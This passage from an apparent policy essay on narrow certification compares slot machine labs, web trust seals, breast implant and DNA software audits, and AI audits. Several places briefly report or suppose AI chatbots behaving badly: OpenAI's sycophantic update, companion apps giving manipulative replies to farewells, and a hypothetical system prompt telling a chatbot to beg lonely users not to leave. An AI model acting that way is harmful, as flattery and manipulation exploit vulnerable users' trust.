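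Chatbots also have benefits that slot machines lack. They explain, translate and write code, and De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions relieved loneliness. An hour on a slot machine has a predictable average cost, while an hour with a chatbot might be productive or might start a delusion. A limit on time spent would therefore be a much cruder measure for chatbots than for slot machines.

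The commercial incentive differs as well. A casino earns more, on average, from every extra spin. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing power behind each extra message, so long conversations can cost it money unless they lead to upgrades, renewals or useful data. Companion apps with advertising are closer to the casino, because they can earn more when people use them longer.

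Telnaes's patent and the designers' interviews with Schüll also make intent easier to establish for slot machines. OpenAI's written rules, by contrast, discouraged the sycophancy that its training produced. An auditor who looked only for a harmful plan would have missed it, so it makes sense to examine the training signal and the product's behavior as well. In some other products, the system prompt does contain a harmful plan.

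An AI developer can find these harms far more easily than a slot machine laboratory can. It can test a new version on real users and monitor their conversations for signs of harm. OpenAI recognised its mistake with the April update after only two days of monitoring. But it had launched that update without a test for sycophancy, even though it had already taken part in the MIT Media Lab's study of emotional dependence.

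## Whether a narrow certificate makes a harmful design look acceptable

A narrow certificate does no harm if everyone knows how little it covers. The case against narrow audits therefore depends on three claims: people think a certificate covers more than it does, makers use it to exaggerate what was certified, and courts, regulators or buyers examine the design less closely as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a shopper can misread a seal that its owner describes accurately, and a maker can exaggerate a certificate to a regulator who ignores it.

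### Auditing as comfort

The best known theory of how this might happen comes from Michael Power, a British accounting scholar. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to other areas, such as hospitals and universities. An auditor who could not judge the quality of medical care could still check whether a hospital had a system for monitoring it, and organisations responded by building systems that were easy to audit. Power argued that such audits often reassured outsiders that somebody was keeping watch, although the auditor had learned little about the work.

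Power's theory explains how an honest audit can mislead people. But it is an interpretation of institutions, and it does not measure how much any particular audit reassured people.

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use "audit-washing" to describe inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company is complying with norms and laws. As with greenwashing, the company "can claim credit without doing the work". They warn that a poor audit may even excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce.

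One of their examples is about privacy settlements, in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often requires a company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy program. The assessor compares the company's practices with the company's own goals, which is close to testing a slot machine against its maker's figures. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period, and some of those cases suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessment was much more favorable than Google's conduct warranted, but it did not stop the courts from ruling against the company.

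A critical audit can attract scrutiny instead of deflecting it. In 2018 Facebook, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, commissioned an audit of its effect on civil rights. In their final report in 2020, the auditors called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", which produced damaging headlines. Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals. Goodman and Trehu still see a risk of audit-washing, because the audit followed no fixed standard and nothing obliged Facebook to act. Their complaint about enforcement is fair, but few readers of the report could have concluded that Facebook had passed.

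### What buyers read into a seal

We have better data on online trust seals than on AI audits. In the late 1990s, shoppers had no easy way to tell which websites would sell their email addresses or infect their computers. Two organisations, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, began to certify websites' privacy practices for a fee, and certified sites could display a seal. Edelman (2009) studied both in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*.

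There is reasonable evidence that seals influence buyers. Edelman cites research by Baye and Morgan, which found that merchants with seals on price comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. TRUSTe published a customer's statement that the seal had increased registrations, although TRUSTe was advertising its own product. Hundreds of companies also kept renewing their seals, and websites can measure the effect by showing the seal to only some visitors.

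It is harder to show that buyers misread the seal. TRUSTe required a site to disclose how it collected and used personal information and to accept complaints, but had no rule about software downloads or how many emails a site could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share users' email addresses. A test address given to it received 485 emails a week. A visitor who took the seal as a sign of a decent business would have been wrong, even if Maxmoolah had followed its privacy policy exactly.

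TRUSTe's handling of complaints also suggests a gap between what users expected and what the seal covered. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Either thousands of people had expected protection that TRUSTe's rules did not offer, or TRUSTe was failing to enforce those rules. Although its name suggests that users could rely on its certifications, its terms and conditions prohibited them from doing so.

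Some people distrust seals, especially if they doubt the organisation behind the seal or think the company is trying to manipulate them. To measure directly how people misread a certificate, a researcher would have to show it to them, ask what they think the auditor examined, and compare their answers with the real scope. Researchers cannot measure this from prices and registrations, because a seal that everyone understands may also increase sales.

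### Who gains most from a seal

Edelman examined whether certified sites deserved more trust than others. He used safety ratings for about half a million popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program it found on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

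| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman took account of a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms.

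A certificate is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when the people keenest to make a deal are those the other side should be most wary of. Bad drivers, for example, have more reason than good drivers to buy a lot of car insurance. Similarly, a seal helps a company that secretly installs advertising software much more than it helps a famous shop, because the company lacks a good reputation and the shop's customers already trust it. If the certifier checks neither carefully, the less trustworthy company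 has the stronger reason to apply.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and it had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. It charged up to $7,999 a year for a certification and earned nothing from a refusal. In January 2006 its members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software tracked users and could reinstall itself disguised as a printer driver. The FTC and New York's attorney general took legal action against Direct Revenue.

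BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and to have a satisfactory record of dealing with complaints. But the evidence that its seal was a better sign of trustworthiness is weak. Only three of the sites it certified were untrustworthy, and the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine later closed the privacy program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

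TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. The untrustworthy share was zero among its first 28 members in January 1998, 1.8 percent in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse companies then exploited. However, he had no ratings from those years, so he applied the current ratings to the old membership lists.

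The study has other weaknesses. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The 5.4 percent figure covers only popular sites, and the rate among all 1,554 members in January 2006 was 3.4 percent. SiteAdvisor also tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe had never promised to check. Those tests are an unfair measure of whether TRUSTe enforced its rules, but they make the study more relevant to narrow certificates, because users cared about these problems and the certificate did not cover them.

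When an earlier version of Edelman's study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, certification may have improved those sites even though they remained worse than average. Edelman compared certified sites with other sites, so he could not tell how the certified ones would have behaved without TRUSTe.

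Voluntary certificates are prone to adverse selection: a company with a harmful product can seek one to stand out from its rivals. Slot machine makers can't use Nevada's approval this way because every machine in the state's casinos must have it. AI audits are often voluntary, as HireVue's was. New York City's compulsory hiring audits may have the opposite problem, since employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private.

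### What the gambling industry promises

GLI has rules on what its customers may claim about their certificates, but the gambling industry's publicity is looser. SoloAzar's *The Invisible Foundation of Regulated Gambling* (2026), a trade press article based on remarks by GLI vice president Devon Dalbock, has a headline in which GLI explains why technical standards "guarantee trust".

Much of the article stays close to what laboratories test. According to the article, independent evaluation lets regulators and players be confident that results are random and free from manipulation, which a laboratory can largely establish. Under a heading about player protection, the article also lists "responsible gaming mechanisms" among the things that technical standards define.

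But trusting a machine involves more than believing that its outcomes are random. Someone who says they trust a machine probably means that they think it is fair, and that may well include whether it presents losses as wins.

The article is only modest evidence that the industry misleads players. SoloAzar writes for the gambling industry, and much of the article is about stable markets, cybersecurity and fair competition between companies. It shows how the industry describes certification to its own members and to officials, who have the power to ask harder questions about design.

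### Guy v Crown Melbourne

An Australian lawsuit tested how much official approval protects a slot machine's design. Shonica Guy, a former gambler, sued the casino company Crown Melbourne and the manufacturer Aristocrat over a popular machine called Dolphin Treasure. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed her case in *Guy v Crown Melbourne Limited (No 2)* (2018).

Guy's first allegation was that the machine misled players about their odds. Its five video reels look alike and stop one after another at even intervals, but in one version the first four have 30 symbols each and the fifth has 44. The symbols are also spread unevenly. The symbol "10" appears 2, 1, 6, 2 and 4 times on the five reels, so the chance of five 10s on a line is:

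(2 × 1 × 6 × 2 × 4) ÷ (30⁴ × 44) = 96 ÷ 35,640,000, or 1 in 371,250

If the designers had spread the symbols as evenly as possible, the chance would have been 1 in 165,000. Crown replied that no reasonable gambler would expect such a machine, because it would pay back more than 100 percent of the money bet.

Guy also alleged unconscionable conduct, which in Australian consumer law roughly means treating customers in a way that offends conscience. She argued that Crown and Aristocrat were exploiting people vulnerable to addiction. Her lawyers said the "crux" of this allegation was losses disguised as wins.

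The allegation about misleading reels failed mainly because Justice Debra Mortimer found no evidence that players form any belief about the number of symbols on each reel. None of Guy's six witnesses, all former or current heavy gamblers, described such a belief, and nobody had produced a study of it. The judge also thought the odds of the largest wins were so remote that the difference did not matter in practice. This reasoning is weaker for common symbols. Someone who bet on all 20 lines could expect five 10s about once in 18,600 spins, compared with about once in 8,250 if the symbols were spread evenly across the reels.

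Guy's lawyers argued in their closing submissions that the uneven reels create near misses. They had not included this in their written claim, so the judge did not consider it. The case therefore did not decide whether near misses created by the reel layout can be unlawful.

Guy had more success with her argument about the payback percentage. Dolphin Treasure's information screen lists a "theoretical return to player" of about 88 percent, which she argued implies that a player will keep about 88 percent of the money staked in a session. The judge agreed that the screen gives this false impression. The percentage is the average return over all 35.64 million possible outcomes. At the fastest legal speed, one spin every 2.14 seconds, a machine would take about 2.4 years of continuous play to complete that many spins. But the judge held that the screen causes at most some initial confusion, which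 would clear up once a gambler started betting or read the casino's brochures.

This finding is evidence that people misread approved statements. Aristocrat's wording closely followed an example in the official technical standard, and its witness Natalie Bryant testified that the regulator would be unlikely to accept anything else. The display came from a 1999 recommendation by Australia's Productivity Commission, which suggested vivid explanations and trials with consumers. The Commission calculated that a player betting on one line of one machine would need 188 years of ordinary play for an even chance of the top combination. The judge noted that the information now on screen bears little or no resemblance to the Commission's suggestions.

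Approval mattered more to the unconscionability claim. The judge rejected the main version of that claim for two reasons. Every feature Guy complained about had been "the subject of regulatory approval under a highly prescriptive scheme" that included an assessment of fairness, and Guy had described a hypothetical group of vulnerable players without proving that Crown had exploited any real ones.

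The judge relied on the first reason even though no rule expressly dealt with the uneven reels. She explained this gap by citing Bryant's testimony that, to Bryant's knowledge, no regulator had ever raised the reels as a concern. The judge therefore counted the regulator's silence in the design's favor, as part of what it had approved. On losses disguised as wins, she noted that the screen always shows both the bet and the amount won. She found no evidence that displaying the net loss would help, although experiments by Jensen, Dixon and others had already found that players who experience more disguised losses overestimate their wins.

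Even so, approval did not spare the design from scrutiny in this case. The trial took more than two weeks and produced over 40,000 pages of evidence, and the judge went to the casino to see the machine in use. She did not decide whether approval would have protected the machine if she had found it misleading, and called the question complex. She also suggested that the regulator might review its rules on the payback display. Since she gave the second reason as a separate basis for dismissal, Guy would probably have lost even without the approval.

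Regulators have also used certification or approval as a reason to do less, believing that somebody was already checking. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private trust seals, naming TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. In Nevada's 1983 hearing on virtual reels, Board member Hyte opposed labeling machines with their odds because the state could control them through its approval process.

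### The PIP breast implants

A dispute over breast implants raised the question of what a certifier owes to people who rely on its certificate. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before sales stopped in 2010, according to FDAnews. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body (an organisation that assesses medical devices under European law), had certified PIP.

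TÜV maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* adds that PIP systematically concealed its use of other materials and that courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV.

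Courts disagreed about whether this was a sufficient defense. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a commentary by the law firm CMS on a ruling against TÜV, explains that the court recognised a wide public duty towards patients and distributors and thought a thorough inspection could have discovered the fraud.

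In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the role of notified bodies but did not decide whether TÜV was liable, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) warned that the judgment could increase uncertainty because national courts would apply different rules.

TÜV then won in most places. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favor and notes that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. In France, after six Supreme Court decisions in 2018, the Paris Court of Appeal cleared the company of liability to many of the plaintiffs but not all, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) acknowledges.

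PIP differs from a slot machine maker because it secretly departed from its approved specification. A closer parallel would be a casino machine running unapproved software, which authentication exists to catch. The case is more relevant to how people understand certificates. A patient who heard that a safety body had certified her implants would naturally assume that somebody had examined implants, but TÜV had examined procedures, much as Power described. The lawsuits don't show, however, that surgeons or health authorities would have tested the silicone themselves without TÜV.

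### How much the certificate adds

A defender of the laboratories could say that slot machines look acceptable because they are legal. The Australian state of Victoria legalised them in 1991, although an official inquiry had recommended against it. When Victoria's regulator decides whether to approve a machine, it must consider player return, fairness, security and responsible gambling, along with its technical standards. The laboratory's certificate is only one of the things it considers. Most players have probably never heard of the laboratory, and they may think a machine is acceptable because the state lets a licensed casino offer it.

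This objection is strong for gambling. The judge in Guy v Crown relied on the whole system of regulation and hardly at all on the laboratory's work. If Victoria abolished laboratory testing and kept the licences, Crown could still argue that the state had approved the machine. The objection is weaker where no licence exists. OpenAI did not need a state's approval to release its sycophantic update, so an outside certificate might do more to make such a product look acceptable.

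Certification also prevents dishonesty. A player who believes that an approved machine is not secretly rigged is usually right, because of the laboratory's work. If TRUSTe's figures are accurate, it turned away about one applicant in eight. A narrow certificate is harder to dismiss than a worthless one because it contains some truth, and people who trust a machine because of it are only partly mistaken.

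The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison. To show that certificates protect harmful designs, researchers would need to compare how closely regulators, courts and buyers examined similar products with and without certificates. Edelman compared sites with and without certificates, but measured how the sites behaved, not how much scrutiny they received. The Australian judgment shows how one judge reasoned about an approved machine, with no unapproved machine for comparison.

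### AI audits

For AI, the best-supported claim is that makers use audits to suggest more than the audits cover. HireVue presented an audit of one kind of assessment as representative of others, and according to the German Marshall Fund, it let people see the result only after they signed a non-disclosure agreement. This made it harder for reporters and job candidates to check what the audit covered. Edelman's study suggests that companies with worse practices will be especially interested in such certificates if auditors make them easy to get. But HireVue is only one company, and the figures on seals are about twenty years old.

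The claim that people misread AI audits is plausible, and evidence from web seals and the Australian payback display indirectly supports it. A job candidate has less to go on than a slot machine player, who can at least see their losses. Asking candidates or chatbot users what they think an "independent audit" covered would test the claim directly. This would be cheap and would give better evidence than any comparison with gambling.

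The claim that AI audits reduce scrutiny is still conjecture. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that an audited company faces less pressure to change, because regulators may see no need to investigate further and critics may be too exhausted to continue. However, it does not name a regulator that dropped an investigation for this reason. One of its own examples suggests that audits by outsiders can increase scrutiny. The news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, started a long public argument about racial bias, although the courts kept using the program. HireVue was also accused of a publicity stunt over its audit.

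An audit may reduce scrutiny in ways that leave little public record. An employer choosing hiring software might skip its own tests after seeing a vendor's audit, and an official with a long list of complaints might start with unaudited companies. Researchers could look for the effect on employers by asking which checks they ran before buying audited tools and which they ran before buying unaudited ones.

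## The case for keeping certification narrow

If people read too much into certificates, auditors could certify more, or keep certification narrow and say so plainly. The case for keeping it narrow rests on the premises that two competent auditors should reach the same answer and that auditors have no authority to decide how much harm is acceptable. The other premises are that broad criteria are vague, and so easy to satisfy on paper, and that other laws can deal with whatever the certificate leaves out.

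### Consistent answers

If one laboratory would pass a product and an equally competent one would fail it, a certificate mostly shows which laboratory the maker chose. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board has a rule against this in *ISAE 3000 Revised*, its standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts. Accountants may normally accept such work only if the criteria are reliable, meaning that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not meet this requirement.

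*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI. The paper recommends a "precise and narrow audit scope", with criteria that an auditor can verify or observe, so that the auditor can say unambiguously whether the product meets each one. Lam, Davidovic and their colleagues work for BABL AI, a company that sells audits under New York City's hiring law.

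Lam and colleagues also describe opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to pass it. They say that little or nothing stops AI auditors from making their audits easy. Clear criteria would reduce this danger. If the criterion were "does not manipulate users", a company could hire whichever auditor interpreted manipulation most leniently, but auditors have much less room to interpret a chi-squared test in a company's favor.

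But auditors can test some design features just as consistently. Two laboratories given a slot machine's design documents should get the same count of clustered blanks or losses disguised as wins.

Tests of chatbots are less exact but still repeatable. In the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, 31 percent of Replika's 200 replies to a farewell were manipulative. The margin of error from chance is about:

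1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200) = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points

Two laboratories might disagree about an app near a legal limit, but they would be very unlikely to confuse Replika with Flourish, which had no manipulative replies. They would need shared instructions for classifying replies, because the formula does not account for differences in judgment.

The IAASB also requires criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral and understandable, as well as reliable. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of people relying on the report. A randomness test is very reliable but far from complete for someone deciding whether to play.

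Lam and colleagues' own criteria go well beyond what is easiest to count. New York's law requires only the impact ratios, but their criteria also cover how the company manages bias and assesses its risks. For example, the company must show that whoever is responsible for managing bias has enough influence to change the product, which an auditor can check through documents and interviews. So the premise about consistency supports writing criteria carefully, but it is a weak reason to leave design out.

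### Authority to set limits

Nobody elects auditors, and the company they assess often pays them. Reasonable people disagree about how much money adults should be free to lose on a game, or how flattering a chatbot may be. A laboratory that failed a lawful product because its staff disapproved of it would be making law without a mandate. Even experts who share a goal can disagree on how to measure it. Lam and colleagues make this point about fairness, which has competing mathematical definitions.

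This is a strong objection to auditors setting their own limits, but not to their applying limits that somebody else has set. The Nevada Gaming Commission made a judgment about how much players may lose when it set the minimum payback at 75 percent, and the laboratories do the calculation. The laboratories could apply a limit on near misses in the same way.

AI has few such limits, so somebody would have to write them. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board that would keep audit standards up to date, with continuing participation by developers, auditors, governments and the public. They consider industry-led standards not credible and expect fixed standards to become outdated within a year or so. The board might not be elected either, and industry could capture it, a risk they acknowledge from other fields. Still, the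 public could challenge its decisions more easily than a private contract between a company and its auditor.

Choosing a narrow scope is also a value judgment, because somebody has to decide which harms do not need a test. The IAASB gives the example of an organisation that asks for a report on some programs with good environmental results. It may be leaving out more important programs with worse results. Everything in the accountant's report could be true, and readers could still get the wrong impression.

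The IAASB suggests that accountants consider who chose the criteria and why anything was left out. It thinks an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to choose the criteria. An auditor who accepts the client's scope without asking these questions still relies on a value judgment, made by the client.

### The DNA software audits

The best evidence that vague criteria are easy to satisfy comes from American crime laboratories. They use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse difficult DNA samples, such as mixtures from several people. An analyst gives the software data from the crime scene sample, a suspect's DNA profile, and an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the evidence. For a mixture from three people, it could be:

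LR = P(evidence | suspect and two unknown people) ÷ P(evidence | three unknown people)

A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a third unknown person did. A ratio below 1 points away from the suspect. A serious error could therefore help convict an innocent person or clear a guilty one.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied how laboratories test this software before using it in criminal cases. The paper calls these tests audits, although each laboratory is checking a system it wants to use. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard for the tests, ASB 018, in 2020. As Jin and colleagues read it, the standard is mainly meant to make laboratories find out which kinds of sample the software handles well enough and not use it on the rest.

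The researchers found five public audit reports, completed between 2016 and 2024. New York City's medical examiner produced two, and laboratories in Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida, produced one each. All five covered STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Its makers say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

Jin and colleagues listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and, where the wording was ambiguous, gave it the most permissive reading. For instance, they accepted two samples as "sufficient studies" if the samples captured at least one source of variation. All five audits complied on this reading, but when Jin and colleagues compared the reports with the standard's goals, the audits fell short at every stage.

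| Goal of the standard | What it requires | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with its user | "Include evaluating user input parameters" | Palm Beach and Maryland used the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Define acceptable performance in advance | "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Maryland reported false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software performed "as expected" |
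| Test enough samples | "Perform sufficient studies" | Maryland tested precision on one four-person mixture, while New York's later audit used eight samples |
| Set boundaries on use | Nothing explicit | No laboratory used the failures it saw to rule out any type of sample |

A laboratory that gives the software the true number of contributors takes a serious shortcut, because analysts often get the number wrong and the laboratory cannot detect the errors that result. In New York's later audit, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then wrongly excluded several people who had contributed.

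The study has limits. Jin and colleagues had only five reports, though they would expect about 100 to exist, and all five shared a template from STRmix's developers. Only Maryland claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the audits predated it. A stricter assessor might have failed some of them. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The study doesn't show that STRmix is unreliable. But it shows how little work the standard's wording requires, and the older audits suggest that laboratories could comply without changing what they already did.

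However, criteria can be vague and still narrow. "Address precision", for example, is a vague instruction about a single property. ASB 018 is also too narrow in one respect, because it defines the system as software and hardware and leaves out the analyst. Jin and colleagues recommend making requirements more specific rather than covering fewer subjects. They want standards to specify who must do each task and what the minimum is, and to include preliminary steps such as writing down which samples the laboratory intends to analyse.

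New York's hiring law has the opposite fault. Its formula is specific, but an auditor can complete the audit without checking whether the tool picks suitable people. Lam and colleagues warn that an audit may lack the force to change anything if its requirements are too broad, and may become a checklist if they are too restrictive.

### Other laws

An audit is only one way to control a harmful product. Legislatures can ban features, regulators can refuse licences, consumer protection agencies can act against misleading claims, and injured people can sue. Unlike private auditors, courts can demand documents and hear both sides, and their decisions can be appealed. It makes sense to let laboratories establish the facts and leave these institutions to decide what to do about them.

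American courts have sometimes divided the work this way in DNA cases. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, US v. Ortiz and US v. Johnston, in which courts excluded software results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

In US v. Anderson, a federal court in Pennsylvania instead counted the software's compliance with ASB 018 and another set of standards in favor of admitting the evidence. Compliance was only one factor, so the case doesn't prove that the court admitted bad evidence. But the study suggests that compliance with ASB 018 may mean very little. The Australian judge in Guy v Crown similarly gave weight to a regulator's approval of features that no rule expressly covered. The division of labor fails if judges treat a narrow certificate as evidence about the whole product.

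The case for narrow certification also fails if nobody else has the power to block harmful products, or if those who have it lack information. Nevada's officials can refuse a harmful slot machine but may lack evidence about its players. ChatGPT needed no licence, so the states suing OpenAI are acting after the alleged harm. A lawsuit may compensate victims and deter other companies, but it cannot protect the first people hurt.

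### A harmful feature outside the scope

Suppose the maker of a companion app hires an auditor to certify only that it stores users' messages securely. The storage is excellent, but while checking it, the auditor finds that the system prompt tells the chatbot to beg lonely users not to leave. The instruction may be legal, and the audit's criteria do not mention it. The auditor could certify the storage and say nothing, refuse to certify it, or certify it and report the instruction.

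Refusing to certify the app is hard to justify if it meets the agreed criteria. The company could go to another auditor, and the public might never learn about the instruction. But refusing is reasonable if the certificate would mislead people. Under the IAASB's rules, an accountant who finds partway through that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. One who continues must qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one. Here, the auditor could probably certify the app for "secure message storage" but not as "safe for users".

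*Duty To Report Safety Violations* (1989), an opinion by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, concerns an engineer hired to check only the structure of an occupied apartment building. The structure was sound, but the client told him that the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. He warned the client that people could be injured and briefly mentioned the conversation in his confidential report, but he did not tell the authorities. The board ruled that not telling them was unethical, because public safety takes priority over a client's confidentiality.

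The board was more cautious in a case summarised in a later NSPE opinion. An engineer inspecting a bridge for pavement damage noticed an apparent defect in a wall, close to where a police car had crashed through and the officer had died. He told his client, who told the public agency in charge of the bridge. The engineer agreed to leave the defect out of his final report but kept it in his notes. The board approved, because he had only looked at the wall and was speculating about the cause. But it said he had to make sure the agency followed up, and consider other steps if it did not.

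Accountants have a duty that depends more on whether the client has broken the law. IESBA's *Responding to Non-compliance with Laws and Regulations*, an international ethics standard in force since 2017, applies when an accountant becomes aware of a potentially illegal act by a client or employer. ICAEW's *Guidance on NOCLAR* tells chartered accountants in England and Wales to alert management where appropriate and then take any further action the public interest requires. According to CPA Australia, its members can properly report such an act to an authority without breaching their ethics code's confidentiality rule, unless the law forbids the disclosure. IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026) lists harm to public health or safety, an authority's ability to act, and legal protection for the accountant among the relevant considerations.

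Some auditors resist wider duties of this kind. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, proposed tougher rules on finding and communicating clients' lawbreaking. It put off a decision in November 2024 (Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year* describes a backlash from audit firms.

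The companion app falls between these rules. The auditor has written proof of the instruction, but the instruction may be lawful and its effect on users is uncertain. The auditor should certify the storage, state clearly that the audit did not cover how the chatbot treats users, and report the instruction to the company's management in writing. If the instruction seems illegal or puts people in serious danger, and management does not act, the auditor should tell an authority.

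Requiring auditors to publish every troubling discovery would go too far, because companies would respond by showing them less. A confidential channel to a regulator would reduce this problem. Nevada's laboratories already have one, but they have no general duty to report a manipulative design that breaks no rule.

### Conditions for a narrow certificate

Narrow certification is defensible if it meets the following conditions:

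- The certificate says what the auditor did not examine, in words that the people relying on it will see and understand.
- Somebody other than the maker and the auditor has approved the scope and published the reasons for leaving things out.
- The criteria are specific enough that a product can clearly fail.
- A named public body has the power, information and staff to deal with the harms outside the scope.
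- Courts and regulators treat the certificate as evidence only about what the auditor tested.
- The auditor can report serious findings outside the scope without breaking a contract or risking a lawsuit.

Nevada's randomness test easily meets the condition about specific criteria, but the state does less to give its officials the information they need. A company that commissions its own AI audit can write a clear certificate and let its auditor report other problems, but it cannot create a regulator to receive those reports.

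## Rules that test the design itself: gambling and online platforms

Nevada chose not to limit near misses made by clustering, but some other regulators do restrict product design, using two kinds of rule. A feature limit restricts one named feature, such as spin speed, and a laboratory can usually test for compliance before the product goes on sale. A whole-system duty requires a company to find out what harm its entire product may do and to reduce that harm. Gambling regulators mostly rely on feature limits, while the European Union has imposed a whole-system duty on the largest online platforms.

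### Caps and bans on near misses

The Canadian province of Ontario sets a numerical limit on near misses. Harrigan quotes a draft standard from August 2007, under which a jackpot symbol could appear next to the payline at most 12 times, on average, for every time it appeared on the payline. The draft applied this limit only to single-line games. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO), the province's regulator, has kept the number in its current standard and added a version for multi-line games, which counts top-award symbols that land on no payline.

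A laboratory can test the single-line cap by counting stops on the reel listing. If a reel has one top-award symbol with n virtual stops, and its neighbors above and below have a and b stops, the reel passes when:

(a + b) ÷ n ≤ 12

The clustered reel in Harrigan's example has five blank stops on each side of a single jackpot stop, so its ratio is 10 and it would pass. Without clustering, the ratio would be 2.

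Ontario's cap is therefore loose. Suppose each of three reels has 72 stops, one of them a jackpot symbol, and the maker uses the full allowance of 12. A jackpot symbol would appear just off the payline on at least one reel in 42 percent of spins, or 1 − (60/72)³. With a ratio of 2, it would do so in 8 percent. Harrigan suggests a much stricter rule that would allow exactly one blank stop on each side of every paying symbol.

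A maker could also get around the cap, which covers only top-award symbols, by clustering blanks around the symbols for the second-highest prize. The cap does not count near misses on the payline itself, the kind that most of the experiments tested. AGCO's general rule that game designs must not mislead players might cover both cases, but a maker cannot check a game against that rule by counting.

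Even so, Ontario has shown that a laboratory can test for near misses with information it already receives. AGCO could make the cap stricter just by changing the number.

Australia and New Zealand restricted near misses with a general rule rather than a numerical limit. Under the 2007 version of their shared standard, the display of a result "must not improperly indicate a near-miss". Harrigan reads this as a ban, but "improperly" implies that some near misses are acceptable, without specifying which. According to testimony in *Guy v Crown Melbourne*, no regulator seemed to have questioned Dolphin Treasure's uneven reels. This suggests that a broad ban can have little effect if regulators never say what it covers.

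### The draft of GLI-19

On 7 July, the testing company GLI (2026) issued a draft of a new version of GLI-19, its standard for online gambling systems, for public comment. Any regulator may adopt the standard in whole or in part, so its wording could become part of the rules in many jurisdictions.

The draft forbids a game designed to mislead players about their chances of winning. One of its examples is a game that shows near misses for an advertised top award or a bonus round more often than "would naturally occur under the game's mathematics or rules". Because the maker writes the mathematics, it helps determine how many near misses the draft allows.

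The table below compares two invented games. Each has three reels with 72 equally likely stops and pays the jackpot when three jackpot symbols land on the payline.

| Jackpot stops on the three reels | Chance of the jackpot | Chance of two jackpot symbols, then a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 4 | 1 in 10,368 | 1 in 610 |
| 6, 6 and 1 | 1 in 10,368 | 1 in 146 |

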